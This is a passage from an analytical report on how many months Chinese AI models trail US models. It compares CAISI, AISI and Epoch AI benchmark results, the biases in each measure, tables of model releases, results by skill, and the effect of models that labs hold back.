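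- **PortBench**, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language.
- **ARC-AGI-2**, a test of abstract reasoning, which CAISI scores differently from the public leaderboard.

The scores support him on this point. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on these three tests, but by at most seven points on the other six.

Brand's second objection is that CAISI and Epoch AI both test models in simple, standard setups. Developers train their models to work in richer software, such as Claude Code, and Brand thinks a fair comparison would use the tools and prompts that suit each model best. This would probably raise the scores of both countries' models, so it isn't clear whether it would shorten the measured lag. Lambert, his co-author, agrees that the tests are imperfect but thinks closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

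CAISI doesn't appear to have replied to Brand directly, but its report on V4 Pro answers some of his points. It says that CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, not on the basis of the results. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test to check that it was running the model correctly. Two of the three disputed tests are the ones that weren't public. If labs train for public tests, their models should do worse on private ones, so a large gap there could be a real weakness rather than a fault in the method.

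In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, CAISI moved closer to Brand's position. It used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, which raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5% to 10%, and its results no longer included ARC-AGI-2. But CAISI kept the simple setup for agent tasks.

Brand pointed to the ECI as showing a shorter lag, with open models three to seven months behind closed ones since R1. For V4 Pro, however, the ECI lag is no shorter than CAISI's. Epoch AI's September data gives V4 Pro a score of 149.2, a level American models reached between June and August 2025, so it was about nine months behind at release. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released the same week, scored 151.0 and was only about six months behind. CAISI's estimate of the lag is therefore reasonable for V4 Pro but probably too long for China's best model at the time.

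### Biases and their direction

Several other features of these measures make the lag look shorter or longer than it is.

| Source of bias | Likely effect on the measured lag | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developers choose which benchmarks to publish | Shorter | On DeepSeek's chosen tests, V4 Pro matched models about two months old; on CAISI's, it matched one eight months old |
| Labs train for public tests | Shorter | Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more |
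| Difficult areas are missing | Shorter | Moonshot's 35 benchmarks for K3 had no tests of long texts or cybersecurity and no serious mathematics, scaling01 found |
| Evaluators switch off some safeguards on American models | Longer, compared with what customers can use | CAISI did this to measure the models' full abilities |
| The first model to reach a level may have had a lucky score | Longer | American models benefit most, because evaluators usually test more of them |

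The essay *How far behind are open models?* describes the last of these as a winner's curse. If ten models have the same true ability, random variation will make at least one of them score above it. That model then sets the start date for the lag.

Training for tests is hard to separate from real improvement. Lambert says leading American labs pay very large sums for new reinforcement learning tasks, which the labs following them, often Chinese, later buy at a steep discount. He expects Chinese labs to keep up on any benchmark for which someone can build similar tasks. He thinks they focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American labs do, because they want to appear close behind. But he also considers their models strong, and says it would be naive to attribute their results to overfitting alone.

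The lag can also differ between subjects. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, but similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months old. An index that leaves out a subject can therefore overstate or understate the lag, depending on how strong Chinese models are in that subject. Leaving out long tasks is more serious because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. Moonshot published results on some long programming tasks, but token limits and the cost of testing keep most evaluations short.

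#### Cost per answer

None of the three indexes adjusts its scores for what an answer costs. This can make the lag look longer, as when the ECI compares K3 with GPT-5.4 Pro, but it can also make it look shorter. Scaling01 says K3 generally needs more reasoning to reach an answer than American models do, so a lab with few chips could serve fewer users at the same level of ability.

By contrast, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. V4 Pro's cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. Comparing models at equal cost would therefore make some Chinese models look better and others worse.

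#### Unreleased models

Scaling01 suspects that American companies held back stronger models in mid-2026 because the rules on releasing them were unclear, and thinks the companies' longer safety testing could add another month to the true lag.

A stronger secret model doesn't automatically lengthen the backward-looking lag, however, because that lag depends only on when an American lab first reached K3's level. If OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Pro two months before releasing it and Moonshot had K3 one month before release, the true lag between the labs would be one month longer than the public one. The forward-looking lag is much more sensitive to hidden models, because a better one raises the level that Chinese labs have to match.

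#### Evaluators with a stake

The Commerce Department runs both CAISI and the export controls. A long lag makes the controls look effective, while a short one supports making them stricter. The clearer risk is that officials influence what gets published. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months while Commerce's leaders hesitated. In an August letter, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI no longer published its results on how Chinese models manipulate content.

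Private evaluators have connections to the industry as well. Google DeepMind paid for the research paper behind the ECI, and some DeepMind staff helped write it, though Epoch AI runs the index independently. Epoch AI also uses some scores that developers report themselves. It limits the resulting bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish low scores as well as high ones.

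## Chinese and US releases compared, 2025–2026

Twelve Chinese models set a national record on the ECI between January 2025 and August 2026, starting with DeepSeek's R1. American labs had reached the same level roughly three to eight months before each one came out.

The table uses Epoch AI's scores from September 1, 2026, and lists the first American model to score at least as high as each Chinese one. The lag calculation assumes that the American frontier rose steadily from one record to the next, so the lag is somewhat longer than the time since the listed model came out. The range reflects the 90% uncertainty interval of the Chinese score but not the uncertainty in the American scores. The last column compares each Chinese model with the best American model available that day.

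| Chinese record | Released | ECI | First US model at that level | Lag in months (range) | Points behind US best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 20, 2025 | 139.7 | o1, Dec 2024 | 2.7 (2.1–3.9) | 3.0 |
| R1 update | May 28, 2025 | 142.0 | o1, Dec 2024 | 5.7 (4.1–6.7) | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 25, 2025 | 144.8 | o3, Apr 2025 | 3.8 (1.4–7.2) | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Sept 29, 2025 | 145.0 | o3, Apr 2025 | 5.9 (5.5–9.5) | 5.0 |
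| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 6, 2025 | 146.1 | o3, Apr 2025 | 6.9 (5.1–9.0) | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 1, 2025 | 146.5 | o3, Apr 2025 | 7.7 (5.6–8.0) | 6.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 27, 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, Aug 2025 | 7.0 (6.2–9.5) | 6.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Mar 31, 2026 | 149.4 | GPT-5, Aug 2025 | 8.2 (5.2–9.7) | 9.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 7, 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 2025 | 5.7 (5.1–8.5) | 7.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 20, 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 2025 | 6.1 (5.3–8.9) | 7.6 |
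| Qwen 3.7 Max | May 19, 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, Dec 2025 | 5.8 (4.4–6.6) | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, Mar 2026 | 4.9 (3.8–7.3) | 5.2 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro isn't in the table because Kimi K2.6 had come out four days earlier with a higher score. V4 Pro was about nine months behind at its April 2026 release, with a range of six to 11. The official version, released in August, scored 155.2 and was about eight months behind. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, also from August, scored 156.4 and was about six months behind. Leading Chinese labs that released models within a month of one another had lags of five to eight months.

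The lag is at its shortest on the day of a new record. Until the next one, it grows by a day every day. Averaging over all days gives a fairer picture:

| Period | Average lag |
|---|---|
| January 20 to June 2025 | 5.1 months |
| July to December 2025 | 6.4 months |
| January to June 2026 | 7.5 months |
| July and August 2026 | 6.1 months |

The same scores show how long Chinese labs took to match each American record, which is an observed version of the forward-looking lag. For the ten records from o1-mini to GPT-5.3 Codex, they took 6.5 months on average. They matched the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in less than four months but needed more than nine for o3. On September 1, after almost six months, they still had not matched GPT-5.4 Pro.

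Some Chinese models came close to US models with much less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 5.8×10²⁴ operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and about 6.6×10²⁵ for GPT-5, 11 times as many. K2.5 scored less than two points lower and came out under six months later. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and Moonshot had those extra months to use newer methods. Even so, the comparison supports the view that Chinese labs use training compute efficiently.

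### Published estimates in order of date

Other published estimates of the lag range from three to nine months, but some cover Chinese models and others cover open-weight models. The two groups overlap because most of the best open models are Chinese. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated Epoch AI's own earlier finding of a three-month lag. A report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and a supporter of open-source AI, also put Chinese open models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

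| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Edwards and Emberson | Open and closed models in 2025 | 3 months |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| May 1, 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | about 8 months |
| May 29, 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months |
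| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| By September 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese open models and US models | 4 months |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Chinese models under tighter restrictions | up to 9 months |

CAISI had also tested Chinese models twice in 2025. It found in September that DeepSeek's models were behind the best American ones, and in November it called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the American leaders.

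The four-month figure for 2026 is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's own scores. Edwards and Emberson put the average gap at eight ECI points and compare it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, and the frontier usually gains 14 points a year, so eight points take about seven months. The four-month figure may come from a looser rule for when an open model counts as having caught up. The gap in points is safer to rely on, and it suggests a lag closer to seven months than four for the first half of 2026.

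Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6% behind US models in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It linked the change to GLM-5.2, which took first place worldwide in agentic coding. The figure of around 3% that China Daily published in October may continue this series, since both it and the 6% figure were reported as record lows. If so, the gap narrowed quickly, but a percentage gap doesn't translate directly into months.

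Ahmed's nine-month figure may reflect a pause more than a slowdown. American labs had passed Kimi K3's level by about mid-February, a little over nine months before late November. If no Chinese model had beaten K3 by then, the lag would have reached nine months even if nothing had gone wrong at a Chinese lab.

### Differences by skill

| Skill | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Web page design | Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Fable 5 | None |
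| Writing fast code for AI chips | Kimi K3 about level with Fable 5 | About a month at most |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Rewriting whole programs | GLM-5.2 well below Opus 4.6 | More than 4 months |
| Research mathematics | Kimi K3 below GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 months |
| Long cyberattacks | Kimi K3 far below the US leaders | Not measured, but longer than for short tasks |

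**Coding and web design.** Chinese models have taken the lead in web design more than once. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 overtook Fable 5 on Design Arena, a site that ranks models on the web pages they build. Udinmwen (2026), in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*, credits the model's reliable, template-like layouts. A month later Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). People judge such pages partly by their looks, so a high rank is weak evidence of skill at harder programming.

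scaling01 placed K3 at the frontier on KernelBench alongside Fable 5, which was released 37 days earlier. KernelBench tests how well a model writes kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on an AI chip. Better kernels let a lab do more work with the chips it has, so K3's result matters more for labs with few chips.

Chinese models fall further behind US models when they have to rebuild a whole program. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, 18 points behind Opus 4.6 at 60%, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 80%. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, four points behind Opus 4.6 at 79%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. Either training aimed at public tests or a real weakness on longer jobs could explain the larger gap on PortBench.

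**Mathematics.** The leading Chinese and American models now score about the same on school competition problems, but the American models still lead on research-level ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, V4 Pro and the leading American models all scored 95% or more on its three mathematics tests. On FrontierMath, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro when it came out, which puts its lag there at more than seven months, compared with about five months overall. Aigazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks*, a minor secondary source, describes a similar result for earlier Chinese models, with a wider gap on harder problems.

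**Cybersecurity.** The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. GLM-5.2 performed closest to Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, and V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. AISI concluded that these open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the measurements are AISI's. AISI's results are the clearest evidence of a shrinking lag in any single skill.

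The gap was wider on tasks that build on one another. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3 in July 2026, one week after its announcement. In ExploitBench, a model gets a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and has to build the most powerful attack it can. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 32% for K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models reached it in 20 tasks on average.

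**Long agentic tasks.** The two institutes also tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The evaluators limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, which may have held K3 back more than the American models if it needs more tokens per step.

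The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak cyber results. American labs block many cyber requests, so a model distilled from theirs would have fewer examples to copy. Moonshot published no cyber benchmarks, so it may also have trained K3 less in this area. Either explanation would make K3's cyber lag a poor guide to its lag in ordinary programming.

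Office work gives a similar picture. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI labs, tests agents on professional tax work and passes an attempt only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives these pass rates:

| US models | Pass rate | Chinese models | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.8% | Tencent Hy4 Preview | 1.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.6% | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, October update | 1.2% |
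| GPT-6 Astra | 4.8% | GLM-5.3 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3.2% | Kimi K3 | 0% |

The models' ranking is clear, but the scores are a poor guide to how many months separate them. A model that meets 90% of the criteria every time scores zero, the same as one that meets none. K3 and GLM-5.3 were also older than the American models in the table.

### The models of autumn 2026

US and Chinese labs have released new flagships since Epoch AI collected the scores above. OpenAI has followed GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 and then GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2, and Google has released Gemini 4. The newest Chinese models include GLM-5.4, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Qwen4-Max, Kimi K3.1 and Tencent's Hy4. American models still held the top two places on the ECI in November.

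The new Chinese models' lag depends on how much they improved on K3. The next table shows this lag on December 5, 2026, for different scores by the best Chinese model.

| Best Chinese score | US level it matches | Lag on December 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 157.3 (no progress since K3) | Mid-February 2026 | 9.5 months |
| 158.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 9.0 months |
| 161.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 7.4 months |
| 162.5 | Claude Fable 5 | 5.9 months |

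From R1 to K3, the Chinese record rose by about 12 points a year. At that pace, it would reach about 162 in early December, a lag of roughly seven months. But a nine-month lag and a six-month lag differ by four points, and K3's uncertainty interval spans five, so the first results for a new model may not be enough to tell the two apart.

So far the direct comparisons are narrow. Z.ai added image understanding to GLM-5.4 and extended its context to a million tokens, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). The Chinese technology site Leiphone then compared it with GPT-6.2 Astra on creative coding tasks in *实测GLM-5.4*, and its testers preferred GLM-5.4's night-time city scene, game controls and video effects. This one outlet's hands-on trial fits the established strength of Chinese models in visual coding, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.4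 matches Astra in mathematics or long tasks.

Chinese models' price advantage is less certain than it was in early 2025. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of a task at $0.94 for K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored two points higher than K3 on Artificial Analysis's index. Within about a week, three American models also matched or undercut GLM-5.2's $0.32 per task. If Chinese labs were far more efficient at running models, the price gap would probably be wider, though American companies can also accept thinner margins.

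### Models that labs hold back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and restricted it to selected partners, but its employees had used a version since February 24. Counting from the earlier date hardly changes K3's backward-looking lag. By scaling01's estimate, Mythos Preview scores about 161, so Anthropic had passed K3's level by February 24, 4.7 months before K3's announcement. Public American models already imply a lag of 4.9 months.

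The projected lag changes more. Scaling01 projects from trend lines that Chinese labs will reach Mythos Preview's level between late December 2026 and early March 2027. That is 10 to 12 months after February 24, compared with 8.6 to 11 months after the public announcement.

The restriction on Mythos Preview made little difference to the general ability available to the public. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on April 23, scored 161.7, about the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview. The gap was much larger in cybersecurity, the reason for the restriction. CAISI measured 57% for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and 41% for GPT-5.5. Comparisons of public models therefore understated the American lead much more in cybersecurity than in general ability.

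By late 2026 the hidden part of the gap may be larger. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 24) reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some employees no longer think the companies can safely release the strongest. Axios gave no scores or completion dates, so its report can't be used to estimate the gap in months. Suppose an American lab has an internal model seven ECI points above the best public one. If Chinese labs improve by 12 points a year, they would need seven months longer to match the internal model than the public one, but the backward-looking lag would stay the same.

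The lag between public Chinese and American models could also become misleading if American labs stopped releasing their best work. Chinese models would eventually pass the best public American ones, and charts would show a Chinese lead even if the gap between the labs' internal models had grown. Scaling01 suspected a mild version of this in July 2026, when K3 looked close to the frontier but GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 had presumably finished training and not yet been released. Both have since come out.

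Chinese labs also have unreleased models. DeepSeek is reportedly training a model with two trillion parameters, and weeks always pass between the end of training and a launch. But no Chinese lab is known to have withheld a finished model because it was too dangerous. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights 11 days after announcing it. AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks, so Moonshot doesn't seem to have treated K3's cyberattack skills as a reason to wait.

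Commercial pressure also pushes Chinese labs to release models soon after finishing them. Startups need new models to attract users and investors, and a lab with few chips has strong reason to put a finished flagship to use. The internal lag is therefore probably longer than the public one. For K3 the difference was likely a month or two at most, based on Anthropic's six weeks of internal use and the extra month that scaling01 allows for American safety testing. If Axios is right, the difference has grown since then. A secret government project in China could make the internal lag shorter than the public one, but none of the evidence on chips or releases points to such a project.

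### Whether the lag is shrinking, stable or growing

The answer depends on the starting date. Fitting a straight line to the lags of the twelve Chinese records gives these results:

| Records included | Change in lag per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve, from R1 | +1.8 months | −0.4 to +3.9 |
| Eleven, from the R1 update of May 2025 | +0.6 months | −2.0 to +3.2 |
| Six, from Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 | −5.4 months | −13 to +2 |

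The lag appears to grow if the comparison starts with R1 and to shrink if it starts in January 2026, but all three intervals include zero. The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals indicate, because an error in one American score affects several rows.

R1 has a large effect on the comparison because OpenAI had only just introduced reasoning models, and DeepSeek copied the idea while doing so still took little compute. R1's lag of less than three months was therefore a poor baseline, and the later increase partly reflects a return to normal. K3 matters less to the comparison than the attention it got would suggest. Without it, the latest record would be Qwen 3.8 Max from August, which was about six months behind, still an improvement on the winter's lag of seven or eight months.

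Chinese labs' lag behind American labs fell sharply in 2024, before R1, and has shown no clear trend since. In Epoch AI's September scores, Chinese labs took 18 months to match the original GPT-4 from March 2023, but only three to nine and a half months to match each later American record up to GPT-5.3 Codex. (Epoch AI's maximum of 14 months comes from an earlier version of the scores.) The evidence that the lag has shrunk therefore depends on GPT-4 alone.

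The gap is less favourable to China when measured in points. Chinese records trailed the best American model by an average of 4.4 points in 2025 and 7.4 points in 2026. At the ECI's original rate of five points for each doubling of task length, these gaps mean that American models could handle tasks almost twice as long in 2025 and almost three times as long in 2026. K3 narrowed the gap to 5.2 points, close to its level in autumn 2025.

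These figures rule out rapid change in the gap better than slow change. If Chinese labs had gained or lost five months a year since R1, the record would show it. But the compute argument implies slower change. For example, the gap would widen by 1.4 months a year if American compute grew fourfold and Chinese compute threefold. That rate is within all three intervals. With the present scatter and pace of releases, detecting it reliably would take more than two years of records, which means the second half of 2027, counting from May 2025.

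In August 2026, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) said American companies had a commanding lead in resources but "can't seem to pull away in capabilities". The ECI record up to that point supports this when the gap is measured in time, but only partly when it is measured in ability. The simplest description of the period from mid-2025 to August 2026 is a stable lag of about six months, with swings of roughly two months either way. Releases since then don't yet have a comparable set of scores, and most of the Chinese ones finished training before the November limits on overseas chips could affect them.
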